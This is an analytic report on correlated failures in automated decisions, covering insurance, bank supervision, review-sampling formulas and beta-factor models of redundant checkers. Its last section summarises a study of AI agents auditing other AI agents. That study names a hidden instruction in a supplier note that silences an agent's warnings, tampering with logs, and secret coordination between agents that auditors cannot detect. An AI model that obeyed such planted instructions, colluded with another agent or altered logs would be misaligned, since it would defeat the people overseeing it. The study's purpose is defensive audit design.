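| Running example: 5% yearly chance that a further 10% of decisions are wrong | 10.5% |
| Vasicek's model with R = 0.31 | 23% |
| 0.5% yearly chance that a further 31% are wrong | 32% |
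| 0.05% yearly chance that a further 97% are wrong | 1% |

The normal distribution overstates the danger in the first system and understates it in the third. In the last system, the flaw would make nearly every decision wrong, but it occurs on average only once in two thousand years, so a rule based on the worst year in a thousand requires almost no capital for it.

Losses on mortgage securities in 2008 made both objections famous. Vasicek recommends the model for structuring collateralised debt obligations, which divide the losses on a pool of loans into slices. Investors in the safest slice lose money only after the other slices have absorbed all they can. Suppose 5% of mortgages default on average and the safest slice loses money only if more than 20% do. In Vasicek's model, the chance of that is about 1 in 9,000 if R is 0.05, but about 1 in 43 if R is 0.2. A modest underestimate of R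 can therefore make losses on the slice look about 200 times less likely than they are. Bankers and rating agencies relied on data from decades in which US house prices had not fallen sharply nationwide. When they did, borrowers in distant states defaulted together, and investors lost heavily on securities with the highest ratings.

Defenders can reply that the model was only partly to blame, because lenders had also lowered their standards. The assumed average default probability was therefore too low, and a better copula would not have corrected that. Vasicek tested the formula against a simulation of an actual bank portfolio, with 479 loans of very different sizes and fourteen common factors, and found a reasonably good fit in the tail. This is useful evidence that one factor can stand in for many, but because the losses were simulated, it cannot show that real losses follow the same pattern.

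The Basel Committee anticipated some of the criticism in 2005. It said it had chosen the 99.9% level partly to protect against estimation errors and other uncertainties in the model. It also required banks to run stress tests, and said that choosing this formula did not mean it preferred this model to others. The committee has since raised some correlations. Its current *IRB approach* multiplies R by 1.25 for loans to large financial institutions.

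A high confidence level protects an operator less than it seems to if the estimate of R is wrong. If an operator holds enough capital for the worst year in a thousand at R = 0.05, but R is really 0.2, losses will exceed the reserve about one year in 31. Stress tests address this problem better, and they suit automated decisions particularly well. An operator may have no idea what R is but can still ask what would happen if its address data were wrong for three months, and how many decisions depend on that data. The formula is still useful because it shows that assuming independence means assuming R = 0, which is an extreme assumption.

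### How insurers treat correlated AI losses

An operator that can't afford a reserve might buy insurance instead. Suppose an insurer covers 100 operators like the one in the running example, each with a 5% yearly chance of a flaw that costs $20 million. The insurer expects to pay an average of $100 million a year. If the systems are unrelated, the yearly total will usually be within about $90 million of that. If all 100 use the same model and share its flaws, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $2 billion in one year in twenty. Insurers use the term "accumulation" for this build-up of exposure to a single event.

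Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon drew the same distinction in late 2025. He thought insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not thousands of claims from the same AI failure, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*. The insurer Chubb similarly warns in its guide for risk managers that AI errors "replicate across transactions" and that losses may become more correlated.

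Many insurers have responded by preparing to exclude AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from a Washington think tank, reports that more than 60 American property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions that year. State regulators had approved over 80% of these requests by April. A standard exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies took effect on 1 January 2026. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed much broader wording that would exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A filing does not always change cover, though. AIG obtained permission for an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it.

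Other insurers limit the correlated part of the risk and cover the rest. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Chubb agreed to cover some AI risks but excluded "widespread" incidents, in which one model failure affects many clients at once. This approach is roughly consistent with the arithmetic, since an insurer can easily pool case-specific errors. Such cover is less useful to an operator, who can usually absorb case-specific errors without insurance and wants protection against shared flaws.

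Some specialist insurers offer AI cover, but in small amounts. CSIS reports limits of $25 million per customer at Armilla and $50 million at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Either would cover the $21 million loss in the running example, but probably not a class settlement like Equifax's. Munich Re sells a policy that pays when a system's measured performance falls below an agreed level. This policy could cover a shared flaw directly if the measurement detected it.

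AI developers have the same difficulty on a larger scale. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance cover for emerging AI risks. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity.

The exclusions also reflect insurers' worries about copyright lawsuits, rapidly growing litigation and their inability to see how customers use AI, so they shouldn't be read as a measurement of R. Insurers have little data on any of this. In a mid-2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London insurance market, quoted by CSIS, most answers rested on opinion rather than data. Reinsurance News reports that Lloyd's urged caution in 2026 because of uncertainty about the severity and aggregation of cyber losses, and was updating the disaster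 scenarios it uses to test them. These scenarios are much like a bank's stress tests, which address the same kind of uncertainty.

The retreat has critics within the industry. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). CSIS proposes that the US government prepare to cover catastrophic correlated AI losses above some level, as it does for terrorism and nuclear accidents. It acknowledges that AI losses would be harder to define, because a nuclear accident happens at one known site, while a model defect could affect thousands of businesses with no common regulator.

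### What bank supervisors ask for

Bank supervisors recognised correlated model errors before insurers did. American guidance from 2011 advised banks to consider risks from assumptions, data and methods that several models share. The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued in April 2026, keeps that advice. It recommends assessing models individually and together, including anything "that could adversely affect several models and their outputs simultaneously".

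The guidance leaves large gaps in protection against shared flaws. It does not cover generative or agentic AI, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical or economic theory behind them, so an averaging rule like Robodebt's would probably fall outside it. Banks that ignore the guidance will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

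*Guideline E-23*, from Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), explicitly covers AI and takes effect on 1 May 2027. It also comes closest to a capital charge for model errors. It lists "allocating capital reserves to cover potential losses" among the ways to manage the risk that remains after other controls. This is only an example, alongside more conservative models and contingency plans, so a bank would still have to decide how large a reserve to hold.

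In the UK, the main concern has been the financial system as a whole. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warns that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. Each firm could appear well run, because the danger comes from the weaknesses they share. The Bank planned to monitor the problem and consider later whether more measures were needed.

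Members of Parliament's Treasury Committee thought the Bank of England was taking a wait-and-see approach. The Bank disagreed and told them it was running scenario analysis and simulations, focused on whether AI trading agents might all sell at once during a crisis, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). A group convened by the Bank has also looked at operational failures. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a workshop on how shared technical dependencies could create common points of failure across firms.

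## How much review does it take to catch a shared flaw?

In the running example, a flaw that lasts all year costs $20 million, and one that somebody stops after five days costs about $270,000. The per-case rule leaves this saving out of the value of review, because it counts only the error in the case under review. A better calculation treats the reviewers as a detector. They check randomly chosen decisions, and the errors they find eventually reveal the flaw in the system.

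### How many errors occur before anyone notices?

Suppose reviewers check a share r of all decisions and catch an error with probability d when they see one. Each wrong decision then has a probability of r × d of becoming a caught error. If the operator recognises the flaw after k caught errors, the average number of wrong decisions the flaw has produced by that time is

k/(r × d).

At a review rate of 0.5%, for example, reviewers catch one in 250 wrong decisions, so the system has made about 1,250 wrong decisions by the time they have caught five.

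The formula does not include the share of decisions that the flaw spoils, because a flaw that spoils more decisions produces errors faster, but reviewers also find them faster. A flaw that spoils 10% of decisions produces 1,250 errors in less than five days, while one that spoils 1% takes about six and a half weeks to do the same damage.

The value of k depends on the reviewers. If a reviewer suspects the program after seeing one swapped date, k is 1. Setting k to 5 allows for an office that takes the first few errors for ordinary mistakes.

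### The square-root rule

Let V be the number of decisions a year and λ the average number of new flaws a year. Reviews cost c × r × V a year. Each flaw produces k/(r × d) errors at a loss of L each, so the average yearly cost of reviews and flaws together is

crV + λkL/(rd).

More review raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest where its derivative with respect to r is zero, which happens when cV = λkL/(r²d). The best review rate is therefore

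r* = √(λkL/(cdV)).

At this rate the two terms are equal, so on average the operator spends as much on reviews as it loses to flaws. The table applies the rule to the running example, with λ = 0.05.

| | Flaw recognised after 1 caught error | After 5 caught errors |
|---|---|---|
| Best review rate | 0.20% | 0.46% |
| Reviews per year | 2,040 | 4,560 |
| Cost of reviews per year | $6,100 | $13,700 |
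| Wrong decisions before recognition | 610 | 1,370 |
| Time to recognition | 2.2 days | 5 days |
| Average cost of flaws per year | $6,100 | $13,700 |

The per-case rule leads to no review, and errors then cost an average of $2 million a year. Reviewing every case costs $3 million and leaves about $200,000 of ordinary errors. With 4,560 random reviews, the total cost is about $1.02 million, nearly all of it from case-specific errors that would cost more to find than to leave uncorrected.

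If nothing else would have stopped the flaw within the year, these reviews save an average of about $216 each, compared with $1.60 under the per-case rule. Most of the savings come from the first few hundred reviews, and the last one saves about $3, which is what it costs.

The sample also removes most of the tail loss. A flawed year costs about $1.3 million instead of $21 million, so the lender with $10 million of capital would survive it. Reviewers may by chance take longer to recognize a flaw, but it has only about a 1% chance of producing more than 3,200 errors, or $640,000 of losses, before they have caught five.

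The best number of reviews grows with the square root of the number of decisions, so the best share of decisions to review falls as a system grows. The table assumes k = 5 and the same chance of a flaw at every system size.

| Decisions per year | Reviews per year | Review rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 460 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 1,440 | 1.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 4,560 | 0.46% |
| 100,000,000 | 45,600 | 0.046% |

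A regulation that made every operator check 1% of its decisions would therefore require too few checks on small systems and too many on large ones, at least for catching a shared flaw.

Operators rarely know λ, but the best number of reviews depends on its square root, so even a large error in estimating λ raises the total cost only modestly. An operator who thinks flaws are four times rarer than they are will do half the best number of reviews, and one who thinks they are four times more common will do twice the best number. In both cases, the total cost will be only 25% above the minimum. In the running example, an operator who set its sample for a 5% yearly chance of a flaw would have a total cost within 25% of the minimum if the true chance were anywhere between 1.25% and 20%.

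### Control charts and hidden failures

Manufacturers faced this problem long before decisions were automated. A control chart plots measurements from small samples of a factory's output, with limits that the measurements seldom cross while the process is working normally. When a point falls outside the limits, someone looks for the cause. In 1956 the statistician Acheson Duncan showed how to choose the sample size, the time between samples and the limits to approximately maximize average income.

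Singh and Khanday (2016), in *Economic Design of X̄ Control Chart Under Measurement Error*, restate this model and derive the best time between samples. In simpler notation, it is

√(S / (λM(1/P − 1/2))),

where S is the cost of a sample, including the average cost of any false alarm it causes, M is the loss per unit of time while a fault lasts, and P is the probability that one sample reveals it. The 1/2 appears because a fault begins, on average, halfway between two samples.

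If each sample in the running example is a single case and there are no false alarms, this formula gives 2,000 reviews a year, almost the same as the 2,040 above. But reviewers also catch an ordinary error in one review out of 250. If each of these false alarms set off a $1,000 investigation, the average cost of a review would rise from $3 to $7, and the best number of reviews would fall to about 1,340. An operator could avoid most of these investigations by waiting for several similar errors, but then a real flaw would run for longer. Duncan's control limits involve the same compromise between false alarms and delay.

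Reliability engineers have a similar rule for equipment that can fail without anyone noticing, such as a hospital's standby generator. Barlow and Proschan summarised the best inspection schedules in 1965, as Nakagawa (1980), in *Optimum Inspection Policies for a Standby Unit*, notes. The textbook chapter *Inspection Policies* gives a simple approximation for their model, in which a check always reveals a failure. The best interval between checks is

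√(2 × cost of a check × mean time to failure / loss per day of undetected failure).

To use the formula, the operator needs a check that almost always reveals the flaw. Reviewing a batch of 60 randomly chosen decisions is enough. Each batch costs $180, and the formula gives an interval of about seven days between batches. If the operator investigates whenever a weekly batch contains two or more errors, it has about a 97% chance of noticing the flaw in any full week the flaw is active, with about 1.3 false alarms a year.

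Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* treats checking as a continuous process whose rate can vary over time. When the loss is proportional to how long a failure goes unnoticed, the best rate of checking is proportional to the square root of the current risk of failure. By this rule, if a new flaw is 100 times as likely on the day of a software update as on other days, the operator should review ten times as many cases that day.

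In the extreme case where flaws arrive only with updates, 56 reviews straight after an update have a 99% chance of catching at least one error from a flaw that makes 10% of decisions wrong. With four updates a year, that is about 220 reviews, far fewer than 2,040. But an operator would be unwise to review decisions only after updates, because a flaw can also appear when a data supplier changes its format without telling anyone, or have no effect until a certain kind of case arrives.

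All these rules are approximations, but precision matters little. *An approximate optimal economic inspection interval* (Deeb and Hryniewicz, 2004) compares a simple formula with the exact answer for production runs of limited length. In one example, the formula's interval is 16% shorter than the best one, but the result is only about 1% worse.

### Flaws too small to stand out

The formula assumes that somebody recognises the flaw after k caught errors, however long it takes to catch them. This is reasonable if reviewers can tell what caused each error. If they only count errors, a small flaw's effect is hard to distinguish from chance variation.

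An operator who wants a 90% chance of noticing a flaw from the error count alone, and accepts a 1% risk of a false alarm, needs only a few dozen reviews if the flaw spoils 10% of decisions. Catching a flaw that spoils 0.5% takes roughly 4,300 reviews, or most of a year's sample, and catching one that spoils 0.1% takes about 87,000. Recording the cause of each error takes much less work than 87,000 reviews. Five errors in a year with the same swapped date are suspicious even if the total number of errors is normal.

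Some flaws cost less to ignore than to look for. The 4,560 reviews and the errors made before the flaw is recognized together cost $27,400 a year. If a flaw had a 5% yearly chance of arising and would spoil fewer than about 2,700 decisions before it ended on its own, ignoring it would be cheaper on average. Nakagawa similarly concludes that the cheapest policy for a standby generator is never to check it if a breakdown during a power cut costs little enough compared with checking and repairs. An operator who already samples for larger flaws will still find some of the small ones.

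### Flaws in a small group of cases

A flaw may be severe but affect only a few kinds of case. Suppose 10,000 of the million claims involve a foreign pension, and a flaw makes the decisions on half of them wrong. A simple random sample of 4,560 claims includes only about 46 of these, so reviewers take about 100 days to catch five errors.

A stratified sample divides the cases into groups and draws a set number from each. When one group has a hundredth as many cases as another, the square-root rule suggests giving it about a tenth as many reviews, provided that flaws are equally likely in both groups and an error does equal harm in either. The table compares a simple random sample with a stratified sample of the same size.

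| | Simple random sample | Stratified sample |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of foreign-pension claims | 46 | 460 |
| Reviews of other claims | 4,514 | 4,100 |
| Errors before recognition, flaw in foreign-pension claims | 1,370 | 136 |
| Errors before recognition, flaw in other claims | 1,370 | 1,510 |

With the stratified sample, the operator finds the foreign-pension flaw in 10 days and takes only about 10% longer to recognize a flaw in the other claims. When estimating the overall error rate, the operator has to adjust for the extra foreign-pension reviews, or these claims will count for too much.

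Stratifying helps only if someone thinks of the right groups in advance. Northern Ireland would have been a good choice for HMRC, whose flight data missed people who came home through Dublin. Nobody can list every group that a future flaw might affect, so it makes sense to draw part of the sample from all cases, regardless of group.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends a similar mixture for audits that test whether an organisation's staff still understand research that AI has done for them. It gives auditors discretion over what to examine but advises choosing some audits at random or by stratified sampling across the organisation's units, so that trends are meaningful. If staff would fail 25% of audits, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At lower failure rates, its approach relies more on signs of risk to find problems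 early.

### Why checking low-confidence cases is not enough

Many systems attach a confidence score to each decision, and the cases with the lowest scores are commonly sent to human reviewers. Muric and Minton give the mathematical argument for this policy. If a classifier assigns probability p to a case belonging to a category and chooses the more likely answer, it is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. Reviewers with a limited budget therefore prevent the most errors by checking the cases where p is closest to 0.5.

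This argument assumes that the probabilities are correct, but a shared flaw can make them wrong. A program that reads 3 April as 4 March still produces a valid date, so it may assign a probability of 0.99 to that claim and to thousands of others with the same error. Muric and Minton observe that most scores in their record-matching system are close to 0 or 1, so reviewing only the scores in the middle would leave most decisions unchecked. Lonkar points out that a stricter confidence threshold does not necessarily lower the error rate among accepted cases unless confidence is related to loss in the right way.

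Suppose the operator in the running example checks the 20,000 cases with the lowest confidence, at a cost of $60,000 a year. If the flaw's errors all have high scores, the reviewers will never see one, and doubling the number of checks would not help. But if just 0.46% of the flaw's errors fall among the 20,000, the reviewers will find the flaw as fast as they would with 4,560 random reviews. Confidence-based review may therefore detect many flaws by accident. A random sample costs less and works equally well whatever scores the flaw produces.

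Operators can measure how often their system is confidently wrong if they have some cases with known answers. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) does this for AI models that judge the output of other models, counting the errors each judge makes with at least 90% confidence. If these are a small share of all errors, operators can use a confidence threshold to send most mistakes to a stronger checker. Setting the threshold with 384 known answers instead of 96 lowered the median share of cases sent to the checker from 32% to 13%, and the error rate from 5.2% to 2.9%. However, these results cover only the errors a judge made in the test, and not flaws introduced by later updates.

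*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* combines the two kinds of review. A human auditor checks every case below a confidence threshold and a small random share of the cases above it. When the auditor finds an error, the algorithm moves the threshold, weighting the error by one divided by the chance that the auditor would see it. Suppose the random share is 0.5% and the operator is willing to let half of all errors go unaudited. An error found above the threshold then raises it about 200 times as much as an error found below lowers it, because the first represents about 200 errors above the threshold, nearly all of them unchecked. A burst of errors above the threshold quickly sends many more cases to the auditor.

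The method's guarantee depends on the random checks. As the share of random checks shrinks, the share of errors that escape can differ more from the operator's target, and without random checks the bound on that difference is infinite. The guarantee also becomes weak when errors are rare. Since the algorithm only decides what to audit, somebody still has to notice what the confident errors have in common and repair the program.

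Finding a large flaw takes far fewer reviews than proving that a system is currently safe. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) considers systems that approve or block payments, where it may not be known whether a decision was right until a customer disputes a charge. Deng proves that past audits cannot establish the current error rate without an assumption about how fast it can change, because the same records are compatible with every current decision being right and with every one being wrong.

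Deng's method therefore adds a safety margin that grows as the evidence ages, and automates a group of decisions only if random audits show that the group's error rate plus the margin is acceptable. In tests on three sets of financial data, with the margin set to zero, the method automated between 67% and 84% of cases, but people still had to review between 24% and 46%, including the audits. Too few audits delayed automation, and too many eventually increased the total work. An operator who checks half a percent of decisions should be able to catch a serious flaw quickly, but those checks would not show that every part of the system is reliable.

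### Food benefits and errors that leave no trace

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, the simulation of American food-benefit reviews, shows what ordinary review can add to an AI checker. From October 2027, states with payment errors of at least 6% of benefits will have to pay part of the benefits' cost. The November 2026 simulation tests which kind of review would bring the error rate below 6% in the 27 jurisdictions (26 states and the District of Columbia) that start at or above that level.

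In the first approach, a statistical model ranks cases by risk, and staff search the riskiest ones for mistakes. In the second, an AI system reads every file and flags specific discrepancies for staff to check. In the combined approach, staff check the flags first and then give the cases without flags an ordinary review. The simulation assumes that checking a flag takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while searching one part of a case takes 10 minutes and succeeds 50% of the time.

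| Jurisdictions that reach the target | Risk-based review | AI-flagged review | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 25 | 19 | 26 |
| AI can detect fewer kinds of error | 25 | 14 | 25 |
| AI can detect more kinds of error | 25 | 27 | 27 |

Where both risk-based and combined review reach the target, risk-based review takes about seven times as much staff time at the median. In California, AI flags alone reach the target with about a tenth of the staff time that risk-based review needs. In Massachusetts, staff run out of errors that the AI can detect while the state's error rate is still above 6%. The AI can't flag income from a job that an applicant never mentioned, because the file contains no record of it.

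The simulation comes closest to testing a shared blind spot in the rows for fewer and more kinds of error, which change the kinds of error the AI can detect at all. When the AI loses several kinds, flagged review fails in five more jurisdictions, while combined review fails in only one more. Ordinary review accounts for the smaller increase, but staff don't search a flagged case any further, so a flag about a trivial discrepancy can divert them from a larger omission. A variant that also searches the unflagged parts of flagged cases gets all 27 jurisdictions below 6%, but usually at a higher cost.

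These results depend on assumptions about an AI system that nobody has yet tested on this task. The ordinary reviews follow the risk ranking rather than a random sample, so staff would reach a flaw in low-risk cases last. The simulation does not measure how quickly anyone would discover a new flaw.

The simulation's data come from a better method of detecting errors. Every month, states draw a random sample of households that receive food benefits. Auditors re-examine the files, interview the recipients again and collect new information about their circumstances. They record a cause for each error, with separate codes for a programming error and for a fault in a computer-generated mass change. These auditors can find errors that leave no trace in the file and can tell when many errors have the same technical cause.

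Reviews of this kind cost more, but an operator needs fewer of them. If reviewers who see only the file cannot detect a flaw, d is zero, and no number of $3 reviews will reveal it. Suppose an interview with the claimant costs $60, 20 times as much, and catches 80% of the errors. With k = 5, the square-root rule recommends about 1,020 interviews a year. Interviews and flaws together would cost about $122,000 a year, compared with an average of $1 million if the flaw runs all year.

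### Complaints as a second detector

Complaints can reveal errors in an automated decision system, as review can. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* analyses a similar problem in equipment that shows symptoms some time after it fails. The owner can discover the failure by inspecting the equipment or by waiting for symptoms, which correspond to complaints about a decision system.

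Let q be the probability that a wrong decision leads to a complaint that the operator recognises as a sign of the flaw. The average number of wrong decisions before the operator recognises the flaw falls to k/(rd + q), and the best review rate falls by q/d. If the operator needs five signs, complaints make the random sample unnecessary once q reaches 0.37%, or about one such complaint per 270 wrong decisions.

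That is a low threshold for a benefits office that wrongly stops payments. It might gain more from reading its complaints properly than from hiring reviewers. But a complaint counts towards q only once somebody has checked it and connected it with others, and HMRC took weeks to do so while people were phoning to complain. People also complain about correct decisions. When an error benefits claimants or is invisible to them, q is close to zero, so the operator needs the whole sample. Operators seldom know in advance which kind of flaw they will have.

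As discussed earlier, 1,000 random reviews a year pay for themselves if they end a flaw a day sooner than complaints would. If the operator needs five caught errors to recognize the flaw, the reviews take about 23 days on average, so they pay for themselves if complaints would take more than 24. If one caught error is enough, the reviews take less than five days, and they pay for themselves if complaints would take more than six. Complaints took longer than that at HMRC, in Michigan and in Australia.

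### After somebody notices

A recognised flaw keeps causing errors until the operator acts on it. In the running example, each day of delay costs an average of $2,740 a year, so a two-week search for the cause costs about $38,000 a year, more than the reviews and the undetected errors combined. The delay doesn't change the best review rate, because it is the same however the operator found the flaw. Singh and Khanday's formula for the interval between samples also leaves out the time needed to find the cause. An operator with a slow repair process should spend its next dollar on faster repairs or on a way to suspend the affected decisions in the meantime.

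Delays in learning the right answer have the same effect. If reviewers had to wait 30 days to find out whether a decision was wrong, the flaw would produce about 8,200 more errors, six times as many as it produces before reviewers recognize it under the five-error rule.

Once the operator has found the cause, one repair can correct every affected case. In the five-error example, the reviewers have corrected five of the 1,370 wrong decisions, and running the repaired program on past cases can find the other 1,365.

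If this bulk correction reduces the average loss from $200 to $50 per error, the best number of reviews halves, to about 2,280. Bulk correction would also cut the cost of a flaw that ran undetected all year from $20 million to $5 million.

The operator can correct cases this way only if it kept the original inputs and knows which version of the program decided each case. It also needs correct data, because rerunning a sound program on bad travel records repeats the mistake.

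When harm cannot be undone, finding the flaw protects only the people whose cases come later. Suppose each error causes $20,000 of irreversible harm, as when a family loses its home. With k = 5, the square-root rule gives about 45,600 reviews a year, and an average of 137 families would be harmed before anyone recognises a flaw. But at that cost per error, ordinary errors alone make a $3 review worth $80, so under the per-case rule the operator should already check every decision before it takes effect.

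## What does reliability engineering say about adding a second check?

In the running example, a reviewer who checks every decision still misses 20% of the errors. If an error can cause a family to lose its home, the operator might ask a second reviewer to check every case. Multiplying the two miss rates gives an estimate that only 4% of errors would get past both. Nuclear engineers once multiplied failure probabilities in the same way for backup pumps and valves. They stopped relying on the result in the 1970s, because a backup can fail for the same reason as the equipment it backs up.

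### Why engineers stopped multiplying

As the example of the technician and the three instruments showed, multiplying probabilities can make a joint failure look a thousand times rarer than it is. American regulators were worried about this by early 1969, when the Atomic Energy Commission asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for common-mode failures. *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), from the commission's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), quotes a 1971 rule that required designers to consider "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements". In March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the material around some cables. The fire disabled one reactor's emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together. Operators kept the core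 cool with other pumps that still worked.

The Reactor Safety Study, published later that year, was the first attempt to calculate the risk of a serious accident for a whole nuclear plant. Its analysts knew that multiplying failure probabilities could greatly underestimate the risk, but they had little data on shared failures. In some cases they calculated two extremes and took the geometric mean. For two pumps that each fail one time in a thousand, the chance that both fail is one in a million if the failures are independent and one in a thousand if the pumps always fail together. The geometric mean is about one in 32,000. This is a compromise, and nothing about the pumps makes it more likely to be right than any other figure between the extremes.

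Karl Fleming, an engineer at General Atomic, proposed a better method at about the same time. He divided a component's failures into those with a separate cause and those with a cause that disables all the similar components, and called the second group's share of all failures the beta factor, β. If β is 0.1, both pumps fail about one time in 10,000, a hundred times as often as you would get by multiplying their individual failure probabilities. Engineers can estimate β from maintenance records, which is its advantage over the geometric mean.

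### The beta-factor model

To apply the model to reviewers, let Q be the share of errors that each checker misses and k the number of checkers. A share β of each checker's misses has a cause that affects them all, such as a misleading manual. All the checkers therefore miss βQ of the errors together. Each one also misses (1 − β)Q for separate reasons, and the chance that all k do so on the same error is that number multiplied by itself k times. The share of errors that everyone misses is therefore about

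((1 − β)Q)^k + βQ.

The formula gives a slightly low result. The checkers' separate misses all fall among the errors that the shared cause has not already hidden, so they are a little more likely to coincide. With Q = 20% and β = 0.5, the share of errors that both checkers miss is 11.0% by the formula and 11.1% by the exact calculation.

| Similar checkers, each missing 20% | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
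|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Two | 4% | 5.2% | 11% |
| Three | 0.8% | 2.6% | 10.1% |
| Five | 0.03% | 2.02% | 10.001% |
| Any number | falls towards 0 | never below 2% | never below 10% |

Adding checkers quickly shrinks the first term but doesn't change the second. At β = 0.5, a third checker lowers the combined miss rate by less than one percentage point, and a hundred more would lower it by almost nothing. The combined miss rate for two checkers is close to the 12% that THERP's "high" dependence gives for the same individual miss rate.

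β is not the same as the error correlation ρ. It is a share of one checker's misses, and at this miss rate a β of 0.5 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.44.

### What is a second reviewer worth?

In the previous section's example, where each error causes $20,000 of irreversible harm, a first review prevents an average loss of $80 per decision and leaves $20. The table shows how much loss each additional reviewer, costing $3, would prevent.

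| Loss prevented per decision | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second reviewer | $16.00 | $14.76 | $9.00 | $1.96 |
| Third reviewer | $3.20 | $2.66 | $0.90 | $0.04 |

An operator who assumed that reviewers err independently would hire three for each case. Even a small overlap in their errors changes that decision, because the third reviewer is no longer worth $3 once β passes about 0.04. The second remains worth the cost until β reaches about 0.85.

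### When only some of the checkers fail

In the beta-factor model, a shared cause defeats every checker. Rausand lists this as the model's main limitation. With five components, for example, a failure can affect one or all five, but never two, three or four. This makes no difference with only two checkers, but with more it can make the model too pessimistic.

Suppose three reviewers check the same 250 wrong decisions, and each misses 50. All three miss the same 10, exactly two miss another 30, and exactly one misses another 60. Later models describe this pattern of misses in different ways.

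The multiple Greek letter model keeps β and adds more parameters for larger groups. Each reviewer shares 30 of their 50 misses with at least one colleague, so β is 0.6. They share 10 of those 30 with both colleagues, so the next parameter, γ, is one third.

The alpha-factor model instead counts events by how many reviewers failed. In this example, 100 bad decisions got past at least one of the three reviewers. Of these, 60 got past only one reviewer, 30 got past two and 10 got past all three, so the alpha factors are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. According to *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment* (Ma, Knudsen and colleagues, 2021), analysts can calculate these shares directly from failure records, and the NRC uses the model in its risk models of American nuclear plants.

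The binomial failure rate model represents a shared cause as a shock that each component may or may not survive. Adding reviewers helps against such a shock. If each reviewer has a 60% chance of misreading a confusing new guideline, three reviewers would all misread it 22% of the time, but ten would do so only 0.6% of the time. The model can also include "lethal" shocks that no component survives, which set a floor on the failure rate, just as β does.

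These models were all developed for equipment that rarely fails, so if two reliable pumps fail in the same week, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. But reviewers who each miss a fifth of errors will often miss the same one by chance. With three independent reviewers and 250 wrong decisions, about 24 would get past exactly two reviewers and 2 would get past all three. Counting every overlap as a shared cause therefore overestimates β. In the example, 20 of the 250 wrong decisions, or 8%, get past both reviewers in any given pair. The beta-factor formula gives 8% for two checkers when β is about 0.3, half the value from the simple count.

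Even this corrected β predicts that all three reviewers would miss 6.3% of the errors, but all three missed 4%. An operator who tested only two reviewers could not have discovered this, because knowing which errors two reviewers both missed does not show how many of those a third would catch.

The beta-factor model can also lead analysts to underestimate the benefit of reducing shared failures. If β is 0.5 and better training removes half of the shared misses, each reviewer's miss rate falls from 20% to 15%, and two reviewers together miss 6%. But an analyst who lowers β to 0.25 and forgets to lower Q will calculate 7.25%, because the formula still includes the prevented misses, now as separate ones. According to Rausand, analysts often forget this correction. The C-factor model avoids the problem by expressing shared failures as a fraction of the separate ones, so that removing shared failures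 also lowers the total.

Another criticism is that the alpha factors don't distinguish between causes. If one pump fails because of a bad repair, the chance that the next pump has also failed should depend on who repaired it, but the standard calculation also includes floods and design faults. Ma and colleagues prefer a version with separate factors for each way a failure can spread. Reviewers' records could be divided similarly, into misses that come from the same data, manual or screen. The operator could then estimate the effect of changing one of them.

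### Can one AI system audit another?

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (September 2026), Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the beta-factor model to AI auditors. In their example, an AI agent compares a company's purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts and flags discrepancies. The company's internal audit team checks the agent's work with a second agent from the same model family, using logs that the AI provider keeps.

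Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that each agent misses 10% of faults and that 90% of those misses are shared. The second agent would catch 90% of all faults if it worked alone, but it adds something only when it catches a fault the first agent missed. About 9% of all faults get past both agents, so the second agent catches only 9.9% of what the first one missed. Ghanem and Al-Bander also assume that the audit team reports 60% of the faults its agent finds, so the audit would report only 5.9% of the faults the first agent missed.

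The 5.9% applies to the two kinds of fault that this audit could in principle detect: a hidden instruction in a supplier's note that stops the agent from raising a warning, and a duplicate invoice with a changed payee. The figure is zero for tampering with the logs and for secret coordination between the two agents, because the model assumes that an auditor cannot find either from logs that the company's own staff could rewrite.

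Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the values behind these results rather than measuring a real audit. When they vary the shared portion of misses from 80% to 95% and the chance of reporting from 40% to 80%, the 5.9% figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. They also leave out anything the human auditors would find through their own tests, so a competent team might do much better. The calculation is still a useful warning against the usual practice of choosing an auditor by its overall accuracy, which is a poor predictor of how many of another agent's mistakes it will catch.

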